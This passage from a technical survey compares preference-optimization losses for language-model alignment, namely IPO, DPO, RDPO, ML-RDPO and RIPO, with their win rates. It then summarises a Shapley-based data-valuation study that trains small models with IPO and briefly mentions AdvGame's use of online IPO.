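where a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. This addresses the complaint that IPO treats a trivial improvement and a vital one alike. A second method, RDPO, puts the same rating term inside DPO's sigmoid, so its loss still has no minimum on a unanimous pair. A third, ML-RDPO, adds to DPO's loss a squared penalty on the difference between βh and the difference in ratings, which makes the best gap finite.

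Averaged over the three models, RDPO had the highest win rate and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of RIPO, DPO and IPO. RDPO's loss has no finite minimum, while ML-RDPO's does. In these experiments, using information about the size of each preference mattered more than whether the loss had a minimum. That information has to be reasonably accurate, though, and Viano and colleagues had a dataset in which GPT-4 had already rated the responses.

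*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses IPO as its main training method to study how much different sources of preference data contribute. It trains four small instruction-tuned models, from SmolLM with 135 million parameters to Phi-3.5-mini. The main experiments use a coefficient of 0.1 and up to three passes through each source. Additional DPO runs on the two smallest models use the same coefficient, so differences between the DPO and IPO results may partly reflect differences in regularisation strength.

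AdvGame, a safety-training method from December 2025 that trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other, uses IPO's online form.
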